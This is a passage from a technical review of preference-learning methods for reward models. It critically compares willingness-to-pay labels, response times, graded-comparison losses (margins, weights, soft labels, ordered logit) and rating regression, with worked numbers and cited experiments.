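This is IPO's squared error with the payment replacing the fixed target of 1. A pair worth \$5 gets five times the score difference of a pair worth \$1, and if a pair has several payments, the best fit is their average. Dividing each annotator's payments by their standard deviation stops generous annotators from dominating. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with data on every prompt and answer, a policy that maximises these scores is the best available. The free constant for each prompt is again harmless.

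Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made a total of more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. They estimated that stating a payment took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one pair with a high payment, the question was about common data structures and the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message. In one with a low payment, both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly and one was slightly more formal. The annotators agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set of examples.

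Whitfill and Slocum also compared DPO with CDPO, their version of DPO that uses the squared error on payments. CDPO's error in predicting payments on new pairs was 56% lower than DPO's. This is weak evidence that the payments measure strength of preference, since a model that had learned only the typical size of a payment could also predict them better than a model trained without payments.

### What the experiments found

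The first experiment used two policies that differed on only three prompts, so an annotator could say which policy was better overall. The annotators also gave a choice and a payment for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum then used DPO or CDPO to set a single number, the weight of each policy in a mixture. Across 401 cases, CDPO gave more weight to the annotator's preferred policy 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, with ties counted as right for both.

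This is the paper's best evidence that payments add information to choices. However, each annotator supplied both the payments and the overall verdict, and may have reached the verdict by adding up the payments. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several set-ups and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the reported gap may be too large.

The second experiment used an existing preference model's scores as the true values. Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on pairs from UltraFeedback, giving CDPO the exact score difference for each pair and DPO only its sign. CDPO raised the average true score 50% more than DPO did, and it gained more in 2,000 steps than DPO did in 14,000. The lack of noise favours CDPO in two ways. CDPO's labels are perfect, and DPO's labels are equally consistent for small and large differences, whereas real annotators would probably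 be less consistent on small ones.

The third experiment used the same training procedure with the human payments:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Accuracy weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Accuracy where the better answer is better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
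| Accuracy where it is better in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Unweighted accuracy is nearly equal for DPO and CDPO, and close to chance. CDPO does better on the pairs that annotators or Claude considered important and worse on style, as the theory predicts. The Arena-Hard result is a relative gain of 55%, but both policies lost to GPT-4 more than nine times out of ten. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, and they depend heavily on $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. The table uses $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.01$, accuracy was 50.0% for DPO and 65.0% for CDPO, and with $\beta=0.25$ it was 34.0% for both, well below chance. None of the experiments compares the two losses on a separate preference model.

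### When noisy choices reveal strength

The theorem assumes that a label always names the better answer, but people are often inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" than when they had called it "slightly better", so inconsistency can be a clue to how strong a preference is.

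Suppose that an annotator judges the difference in value between A and B with logistic noise of spread $s$. Then

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{v_A-v_B}{s}\right),$$

so the log-odds of the choice, multiplied by $s$, equal the difference in value. If $s$ is the same for every prompt, then choice rates do reveal relative strength. A preference that holds 95% of the time has log-odds of about 3 and one that holds 73% of the time has log-odds of about 1, so the first difference is three times as large. The two developers in the proof would no longer produce identical data, and enough repeated choices would tell them apart.

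We can't infer how much better one answer is from choice rates if the noise varies between prompts. Suppose avoiding the spelling mistake is worth 0.2 with a noise spread of 0.04, and avoiding the medical mistake is worth 100 with a spread of 20. The log-odds are 5 in both cases, so people choose the better answer 99.3% of the time. Multiplying the value and the noise on a prompt by the same number doesn't change the choice rate, so the impossibility proof also applies to noisy choices unless something else determines the noise. If the spread were 1 on every prompt, a gain of 0.2 would win only 55% of the time, so equal noise is incompatible with near-unanimous preferences over something that matters so little.

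The estimated quality gap between two answers also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Logistic and normal noise give almost the same choice probabilities, but they imply different gaps when those probabilities are near 100%. If people choose the preferred answer 75% of the time in one pair and 99.9% of the time in another, the gap in the second pair is 6.3 times the gap in the first under logistic noise and 4.6 times under normal noise.

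Even when the noise is logistic and equal everywhere, near-unanimous choices carry little information about strength. Estimating the log-odds with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20 choices on the same pair if the true value is 1, about 600 if it is 5 and about 88,000 if it is 10. Most preference datasets have only one choice per pair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a related worst-case result for Bradley-Terry choices with one comparison per annotator. For any training method, there are cases in which the best policy's average value is about $\eta/2$ times that of the learned policy, where $\eta$ measures how sharply choices follow values. The guarantee gets worse as annotators become less noisy, because consistent choices reveal less about differences in strength.

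Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong because the payments in their dataset have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. But the model's logistic noise describes repeated choices on one pair, whereas their distribution shows how payments vary across pairs, which the model doesn't restrict. If every pair had a true score difference of exactly 1, the differences would form a single spike and the model could still hold. Testing the model would require collecting many choices and payments on the same pairs and checking whether the log-odds of the choices rise in proportion to the payments.

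Willingness to pay also requires assumptions. The annotators never spent any money. Whitfill and Slocum cite a finding from experimental economics that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly, but those studies didn't involve pricing chatbot answers. The method also assumes that value is linear in money, so that \$100 is worth 100 times as much as \$1 to the annotator. Some annotators valued improvements relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars, and the dataset mixes the two kinds of valuation.

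### The case for comparing

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons in 2017 partly because people find it hard to give consistent scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues had tested that idea on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). People don't seem to compare things by scoring each one and subtracting. If they did, scores would contain at least as much information as comparisons, since anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher.

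The table gives the revised results from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). In each of seven tasks, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers to either score items or compare them, then converted the scores into comparisons. For the last two tasks, which have no correct answers, "error" means disagreement between workers.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
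|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

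Comparing gave fewer errors in six of the seven tasks. It was also faster in all of them, though the comparing version showed items in pairs and so probably required fewer answers. In the 2014 paper, comparing did better in all seven, with a much larger gap for distances (17% against 46%).

Comparisons give coarser answers than scores, but lower noise can make up for this. With $n$ measurements spread evenly over $d$ items, the average squared error per item is $\sigma_c^2 d/n$ for scores with noise $\sigma_c$ and proportional to $\sigma^2 d/n$ for comparisons with noise $\sigma$. The better method therefore depends on the noise levels and the range of values, but not on the amount of data. The theory doesn't establish at what noise levels one method becomes better than the other. If the values lie within $\sigma$ of zero, the 2014 bounds on the constant multiplying $\sigma^2 d/n$ for comparisons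 run from about 0.00002 to about 10,000. These bounds also assume that the noise level is known and that the values have a known limit, without which the possible error would be unbounded.

Ordinal labels such as comparisons can contain information about size, and can recover it more accurately than scores do. The team repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the items' true values. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. The corresponding errors were 0.444 and 0.508 for piano notes, and 0.358 and 0.350 for spelling mistakes.

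These results are a better argument against scoring answers one at a time than against willingness to pay. An annotator who says how much they would pay still sees both answers and judges the difference between them. None of the seven experiments used that format. Each task also used a single scale, such as miles, so nobody had to weigh a spelling mistake against a medical error.

### Inferring strength from response times

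People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Developers might therefore learn how strong a preference is by recording how long each choice takes, without asking about it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which an annotator accumulates evidence at an average rate equal to the score difference $\Delta$, with random fluctuations. The annotator chooses A if the total reaches $a$ and B if it reaches $-a$, where a higher $a$ means more caution. The probability of choosing A is then $\sigma(2a\Delta)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with the score difference multiplied by $2a$.

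Write $c=1$ for a choice of A, $c=-1$ for a choice of B, and $T$ for the decision time. When the annotator decides, the evidence equals $ac$. Since it drifts at rate $\Delta$, its average at that moment is also $\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[T]$. Therefore

$$\frac{\Delta}{a}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

Quick and consistent choices imply a large score difference. The table shows the formulas' results when $a=1$, and its last column compares how precisely the two kinds of data estimate the score difference.

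| Score difference | Chance of choosing the better answer | Mean decision time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

Response times add a lot of information when nearly everyone agrees on the better answer, but little when people are torn. They can also help distinguish a strong preference from a cautious annotator. An annotator with caution $a=2$ and preference strength $\Delta=1$ chooses the better answer 98.2% of the time, as does one with $a=1$ and $\Delta=2$, but the first takes four times as long on average.

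Li and colleagues fitted this model to the participants in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated further choices. An algorithm that used the response times was consistently better at finding each participant's favourite option in a fixed time. They warn that response times from crowdsourced workers may be unreliable because the workers' attention varies.

That method averages repeated choices on the same pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapt it to pairs that appear once. They first fit a rough score difference $\Delta_0$ with the pairwise loss, and an estimate $t$ of the mean decision time for each pair. They then minimise

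$$\big(c-(T-t)\,\Delta_0-t\,\Delta\big)^2.$$

The middle term corrects for mistakes in $t$. If the true mean time is $t^*$ and the true score difference is $\Delta^*$, the best fit is

$$\Delta=\Delta^*+\frac{(t^*-t)(\Delta^*-\Delta_0)}{t},$$

so the two errors multiply. If both first estimates are 10% off, the result is only about 1% off. For linear scores, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of the ordinary pairwise loss grows exponentially with the size of the true scores, while theirs grows polynomially. Their loss also had lower error in experiments, including one on a dataset of generated images. However, they simulated every response time with the same model that the loss assumes.

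Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to adapt to a new person from a few examples without retraining. They conclude that adaptation from binary choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", but their proof covers only a single-layer network that averages the examples and applies a fixed linear formula. Under their assumed Bradley-Terry model, unlimited choices determine a person's preferences if the examples vary in every relevant feature, so the impossibility comes from the network, not the labels. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) combines choices and response times to estimate the average preference strength of anonymous annotators with different tastes.

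All these methods still require an estimate of how noisy the evidence is, and they assume that the noise per second is the same for every pair. Reading time is a further problem because, as Sawarni and colleagues note, it may depend on the text. An annotator can spot a spelling mistake at a glance but may need a minute to be sure of a medical one. A model that treats fast choices as strong preferences would then give more weight to the spelling mistake.

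Kaufmann and colleagues rely on weaker assumptions. Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of the times, and only within groups of comparable choices, such as those made by one annotator. If $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_k$ are the winner-minus-loser score differences in a group, from the fastest choice to the slowest, the method maximises

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{\Delta_i}}.$$

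This rewards larger score differences for faster choices, and the 1 in the denominator pushes all the differences above zero. For a group with one comparison, the expression is $\sigma(\Delta_1)$, so the method reduces to the pairwise loss. With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the pairwise loss using 61 to 83% of the data.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per pair, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Ranking by real response times performed poorly, possibly because the workers also had to grade and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. Ranking by the workers' stated preference strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points. But agreement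 measures how certain a preference is, so even this gain doesn't show that the model learned which differences matter most.

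## How can a loss use grades and ratings?

Many annotators already grade their preferences as "slightly better" or "much better". Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that developers have used these grades to improve preference models but haven't settled on a standard method. Some developers change the pairwise loss so that strong preferences have more effect. Others model how an annotator picks a grade. Annotators can also rate each answer on its own, for instance from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and a preference model can learn to predict the ratings.

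### Margins, weights and soft labels

Write $\Delta$ for the winner's score minus the loser's. The pairwise loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, ignores the grade. One way to bring the grade in is to subtract a margin $m$ that is larger for stronger preferences:

$$L=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m).$$

Meta introduced this loss in its report on the *Llama 2* language models (2023). The larger of the report's two sets of margins ran from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better". With a margin of 3, a score difference of 3 gives a loss of 0.69, the same as the pairwise loss gives for a difference of 0. Training therefore keeps widening the score difference long after the model ranks the pair correctly.

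Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, use the grade as a weight instead:

$$L=-m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a "much better" pair counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" pair.

A third method replaces the label with a probability $p$:

$$L=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

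*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this *soft label* to Gunter and colleagues (2024) and gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible values for four grades. This is label smoothing with a different amount for each grade. For a soft label $p$, the loss is lowest at $\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so these four values give target differences of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

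The table shows how strongly each loss widens (positive numbers) or narrows (negative numbers) the score difference. The margins and weights are 1 and 3, and the soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95.

| Loss and grade | $\Delta=-3$ | $\Delta=0$ | $\Delta=1$ | $\Delta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, any grade | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Margin, slightly better | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Margin, much better | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
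| Weight, slightly better | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Weight, much better | 2.86 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Soft label, slightly better | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Soft label, much better | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Only the soft label reduces a score difference that has grown too large. With a margin or a weight, the difference for a "slightly better" pair can grow as large as that for a "much better" pair, though more slowly.

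Margins also distort the predicted probabilities when annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators call A much better than B, and 30% call B much better than A. The pairwise loss is lowest when the model predicts a 70% chance that A is preferred. With a margin of 3, the loss is lowest at a score difference of 3.3, which the Bradley-Terry model converts to 96%. This may explain why Meta found that margins pushed scores towards two separate clusters, and that larger margins did so more. Meta's team warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the score distribution.

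Weights leave the 70% prediction unchanged because every label on this pair has the same weight. They can change the prediction when the grades differ. For example, if half of the annotators call A much better and half call B slightly better, the weighted loss is lowest at a prediction of 75% for A. Weights also matter when the model can't fit every pair, because they make it fit the strong preferences more closely at the expense of the weak ones.

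Soft labels represent a slight preference as an uncertain one. For example, nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, but only slightly. A soft label of 0.75 gives that pair a suitably small score difference, but it also trains the model to predict that a quarter of annotators would choose the misspelled answer.

In practice the gains have been small. Meta tested the margin loss on held-out comparisons of helpfulness and reported the following pairwise accuracy:

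| Grade | No margin | Small margins (0 to 1) | Large margins (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margin helps most on the pairs with the strongest grade, which Meta considered the most important for training the policy. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin from its next preference model because the benefit shrank as the data grew. Grades may also become less informative as policies improve. While Meta collected its Llama 2 data, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" pairs rose sharply because annotators more often had to choose between two good answers.

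Wang and colleagues compared the losses on 6,766 graded pairs with a 70-billion-parameter base model. On RewardBench, the pairwise loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%, and the weighted loss scored 92.7%. But the team tested up to four checkpoints per loss on RewardBench and reported the best, so a gap of about one point is weak evidence that the weighted loss is better. When they made the same changes to DPO, the resulting policies scored 52.8 (pairwise), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (weighted) on Arena Hard, with confidence intervals of almost 3 points either way.

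They attribute the advantage of weights to the margin loss staying high on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At a score difference of 1 and the top grade, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. But training depends on the slope of the loss, and the slopes at that point are close, at 0.88 and 0.81. They differ more when the model is badly wrong about a strong preference, where the weighted loss is almost three times as steep. Weights may also reduce the effect of labelling errors, which Wang and colleagues expect to be more common among slight preferences.

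### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Margins, weights and soft labels are all numbers that someone has to choose. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the corresponding numbers from the data with the *ordered logit*, a standard statistical model for answers on a graded scale. It assumes that the annotator's impression is the score difference $s=r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)$ plus logistic noise. Thresholds cut the range of possible impressions into intervals, one for each grade, and the annotator reports the grade whose interval contains the impression. A grade with lower threshold $a$ and upper threshold $b$ then has probability

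$$P=\sigma(b-s)-\sigma(a-s).$$

For example, let the thresholds be $\pm0.5$, $\pm1.5$ and $\pm3$, and let A score 1 point higher than B:

| Grade | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | above 3 | 11.9% |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% |
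| B much better | below −3 | 1.8% |

The loss is the negative log probability of the annotator's grade. With a single threshold at zero, there are only two grades, and the loss is the ordinary pairwise loss.

This model also gives a meaning to the margin loss. The probability that A receives at least a certain winning grade is $\sigma(s-a)$, where $a$ is that grade's lower threshold, and minus the logarithm of this is the margin loss with $m=a$. The margin loss thus treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". The ordered logit uses the upper threshold as well. Its push on the score difference is

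$$\sigma(b-s)+\sigma(a-s)-1,$$

which is zero when $s$ is halfway between the thresholds. For "A slightly better" the push is 0.44 at $s=0$, zero at $s=1$ and −0.74 at $s=3$, so the model learns to keep the two scores fairly close. The top grade has no upper threshold. An improvement worth 10 and one worth 1,000 can both be "much better", whereas a stated willingness to pay would tell them apart.

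Ties need no special treatment because they have their own interval. If $s=1$ and the annotator reports a tie, the push is −0.44, towards equal scores. The older losses handle ties in different ways. Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, which is the same as a soft label of 0.5. Giving a tied pair a weight of zero discards it. With Meta's margin of zero, the loss treats a "negligibly better or unsure" pair as an ordinary win.

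A tie label can mean that annotators disagreed about which answer was better, rather than that the answers were equally good. In HelpSteer2-Preference, which Afsharrad and colleagues used, annotators could not call two valid answers equal. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded the result, so a pair is labeled 0, a tie, only when annotators disagreed about the winner, for example when two slightly preferred A and one slightly preferred B. Wang and colleagues left these pairs, 22% of the total, out of their own training. The ordered logit pulls the two scores together on such a pair, which is reasonable if the disagreement is random but less so if the annotators wanted different things.

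The thresholds in the example are symmetric around zero. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that they must be if swapping the two answers reverses the grade. Real annotators meet this condition only approximately. Those in HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, although the second answers may have come from stronger models more often. In five of six comparisons on RewardBench, symmetric thresholds still beat thresholds learned without this constraint.

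Like the pairwise loss, the ordered logit loss can keep falling as scores grow. The pair with $s=1$ and the label "A slightly better" is in the middle of that label's interval, which runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Doubling every score and threshold keeps the pair in the middle but raises the probability of the label from 24.5% to 46.2%. Multiplying the original values by ten raises it to 98.7%. If every pair in the data falls inside its label's interval, scaling up the scores and thresholds always lowers the loss, so no finite solution minimizes it.

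Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds. The thresholds grew throughout training without the penalty, but settled within 100,000 steps with $\lambda=1$. The penalty also limits the scores indirectly, because the score difference of a "slightly better" pair has to stay between two thresholds. It doesn't strictly guarantee a finite solution, since a sufficiently flexible model can still lower the loss on a "much better" pair by widening its score difference without limit. It also means someone again has to choose a number, $\lambda$, whose best values ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the base model and dataset.

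The same paper tests an *all-threshold loss*, which adds up a logistic loss for every threshold, each based on whether the score difference is on the correct side of that threshold. A prediction that is several grades off therefore receives a larger loss than one that is only just wrong. The all-threshold loss usually did worse than the ordered logit with symmetric thresholds.

### Does the ordered logit do better?

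Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench:

| Base model and data | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Ordered logit, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, HelpSteer2 | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| Zephyr 7B, HelpSteer2 | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
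| Llama 8B, HelpSteer3 | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer3 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Zephyr 7B, HelpSteer3 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |
| Average | 75.4% | 76.8% | 73.8% | 78.5% |

The ordered logit has the highest average but scores highest in only three of the six rows. On RM-Bench, another test set for preference models, it scores one point higher than the margin loss on average. Neither comparison includes the plain pairwise loss, so we can't tell from them how much the grades help.

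Each result also comes from a single random seed. An experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues gives some idea of the noise. They moved between 25% and 100% of the grades one step up or down at random and retrained the Llama model each time. Its RewardBench accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, a spread they describe as not meaningful. The 4.1-point lead over margins in the first row is only slightly larger than this 3.8-point spread.

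The model trained with every grade moved by one step scored 84.6%, slightly above the 84.3% of the model trained on clean labels. Such a move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses the winner. The experiment therefore shows robustness to careless grading, as Afsharrad and colleagues say, but it also suggests that the exact grades add little to accuracy on a benchmark that checks only the order. Replacing half of the labels with random ones did more harm, reducing accuracy to 75.7%.

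Predicting the grades of new pairs is a better test of whether the model learned preference strength. The main text of *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports about 55% exact accuracy and 85% accuracy within one grade on validation data from HelpSteer3. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the same method had 29.7% exact accuracy and 72.5% accuracy within one grade. The corresponding figures on its training pairs were 60.2% and 95.7%, so much of what the model learned about grades didn't carry over to new pairs.

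Always guessing a tie would be a useful baseline. In Wang and colleagues' data, it would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs, which have an overall grade of 0. It would be within one grade for about 55%, because another 33% have a slight preference one way or the other. The ordered logit beats this baseline, but not by much.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tried adding thresholds to models they had already trained with margins, weights or soft labels. Those models' predictions were within one grade of the correct grade only 37 to 49% of the time, and the team concludes that the scores and thresholds need to be learned together. But always guessing a tie would do better, which suggests that something went wrong with the added thresholds. One possible cause is that the team fitted them on the models' training pairs, where score differences may be quite unlike those on new pairs.

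The paper's most striking result, an 87% fall in the size of errors, is calculated from raw scores and doesn't account for the models' different scales. When a model ranks a RewardBench pair wrongly, the size of the error is the worse answer's score minus the better answer's. This averaged 3.83 with the pairwise loss and 0.50 with the ordered logit. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordered logit's scores small, and the pairwise loss has no comparable penalty. Dividing all of the pairwise model's scores by 7.6 would produce the same 87% fall without changing any rankings. A fairer measure would divide each model's errors by its typical score difference. The number of errors doesn't depend on the scale, and it fell by 35%, from 433 to 282.

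### Rating one answer at a time

Instead of grading the difference between two answers, annotators can rate each answer separately. The usual way to train on a rating $g$ is regression, which minimises the squared error

$$L=\big(r(x,y)-g\big)^2.$$

If an answer has several ratings, the best score for it is their average. Because the target is a definite number, the scores no longer have a free constant for every prompt, and they don't grow without limit.

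Training a model by regression on ratings gives its scores a zero point. In HelpSteer2, a helpfulness rating of 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that a regression model's predictions usually stay in that range. A developer can therefore discard every answer that scores below 2, even if that removes all the answers to a prompt that the language model handles badly. The best model trained on comparisons in the same paper gave RewardBench answers scores between −33.5 and 2.7. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one, so no cut-off would have separated good answers from bad ones.

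Ratings can also separate different qualities. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a model that predicts all five can rate an answer as correct but too verbose. To train a policy, though, the developer has to combine the ratings into one number. Wang and colleagues chose the five weights with a grid search over some four million combinations, using RewardBench to compare them. With the chosen weights, the model scored 92.4% on RewardBench, slightly less than the 93.0% of a model that learned only helpfulness.

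Wang and colleagues collected their data to test regression fairly against losses that use comparisons. Earlier studies had used different prompts and answers for the two methods, or had turned ratings into comparisons after the fact. Their annotators rated both answers to a prompt and then compared them. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0% on RewardBench, the weighted loss 92.7% and the pairwise loss 91.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in them. The results fit that view, but they don't rule out that the three methods are equally good, because the team also used RewardBench to pick the checkpoints.

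The two kinds of label were closely related. The grade for a pair correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the answers' helpfulness ratings, although this may be partly because the annotators gave both in one sitting. Comparisons still captured distinctions that a five-point scale missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators preferred one of them overall in 45.5% of cases.

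This extra information helped in training. Starting from the regression model and continuing with the weighted loss on direct comparisons raised its RewardBench score from 93.0% to 93.7%. With comparisons derived from the ratings instead, it scored 92.9%. The difference was larger for DPO, where a policy trained on direct comparisons scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of helpfulness, compared with 32.6 for one trained on comparisons derived from ratings. The order of training also matters. Regression that started from a comparison-trained model reached only 92.2% on RewardBench, probably because that model's scores were far outside the range from 0 to 4.

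The main cost of ratings is that people use scales differently. Suppose annotator $j$ gives an answer of quality $q$ the rating

$$g=a_j+b_j\,q.$$

A lenient annotator has a high $a_j$, and one who uses the whole scale has a high $b_j$. If a strict annotator gives the better of two answers a 2 and a lenient one gives the worse answer a 3, regression learns the wrong order. When the same annotator judges both answers, $a_j$ cancels out. This may be one reason comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in most of Shah and colleagues' experiments. But $b_j$ doesn't cancel, so graded comparisons still have part of the problem, because some people say "much better" more readily than others. The thresholds of the ordered logit don't solve this, since Afsharrad and colleagues learn one set for all annotators.

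Wang and colleagues' annotators found grading hard. Their raw agreement on the grades was 0.49, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then kept the three most similar grades for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, and removed the zeros. Agreement was bound to rise because this cleaning removed disagreements, and it reached 0.88. The cleaning helped on RewardBench, where the best model scored 93.7% with all three steps and 92.3% without the first two. However, RewardBench has one correct answer for each pair, so this result is little evidence about questions on which people reasonably differ.

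### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Comparisons are easier to collect in bulk than careful ratings of several qualities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one model on both. Besides the usual linear layer $w$, which turns an answer's vector $h$ into an overall score, the model has a second layer, $W$, which turns the same vector into a list of predicted ratings. The loss is the sum of two averages:

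$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[-\log\sigma\big(w^\top(h_w-h_l)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\big[\|W^\top h-g\|^2\big],$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ belong to the winner and the loser, and $g$ is the list of an answer's ratings. The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets. Both losses shape the same vectors, so the ratings should help the overall score to reflect qualities such as correctness, and the more plentiful comparisons should help the predicted ratings.

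Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the two kinds of label are positively correlated, the average predicted rating of an answer is at least $c\,r-\varepsilon$, where $r$ is its overall score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. A high overall score therefore guarantees decent ratings only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which the theorem doesn't show. Even when a higher score raises this minimum, the predicted rating itself may not be higher.

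In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, joint training raised the RewardBench accuracy of the overall score from 68.5% to 77.8%, and that of the average predicted rating from 66.0% to 79.9%. Some of the gain may come from additional data, because the joint model was trained on both datasets and each baseline on only one.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment by deriving comparisons from the UltraFeedback ratings, so that all the models trained on the same answers. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, joint training raised the accuracy of the overall score from 52.9% to 56.4% and that of the ratings from 50.0% to 56.3%. Even the improved accuracies are not far above the 50% that random guessing would score. Zhang and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model outperforms one with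 70 billion parameters, but the scores were 89.0% and 88.8%, and the smaller model was trained on 40,000 comparisons as well as HelpSteer2.

The plain margin loss gave inconsistent results in these experiments. With 40,000 comparisons, it raised the accuracy of a Gemma model from 64.2% to 66.1% but lowered that of the Mistral model from 68.5% to 62.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a policy optimises the scores. They used each preference model to choose the best of up to 405 answers to prompts from a different source than the training data, and had a larger preference model judge the choices. As the number of answers grew, the judged quality kept rising with the joint model but fell with an earlier method that also trains the preference model to generate text. Averaging the scores of separately trained comparison and ratings models did worse in this test than using the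 comparison model alone, which suggests that a weak ratings model can do harm unless it also learns from the comparisons. The joint model also did best when the team trained policies by reinforcement learning. With Mistral as the base, however, the ordinary preference model showed no clear decline on unfamiliar prompts, so the joint loss may be less necessary for stronger models.

### Predicting a distribution over ratings

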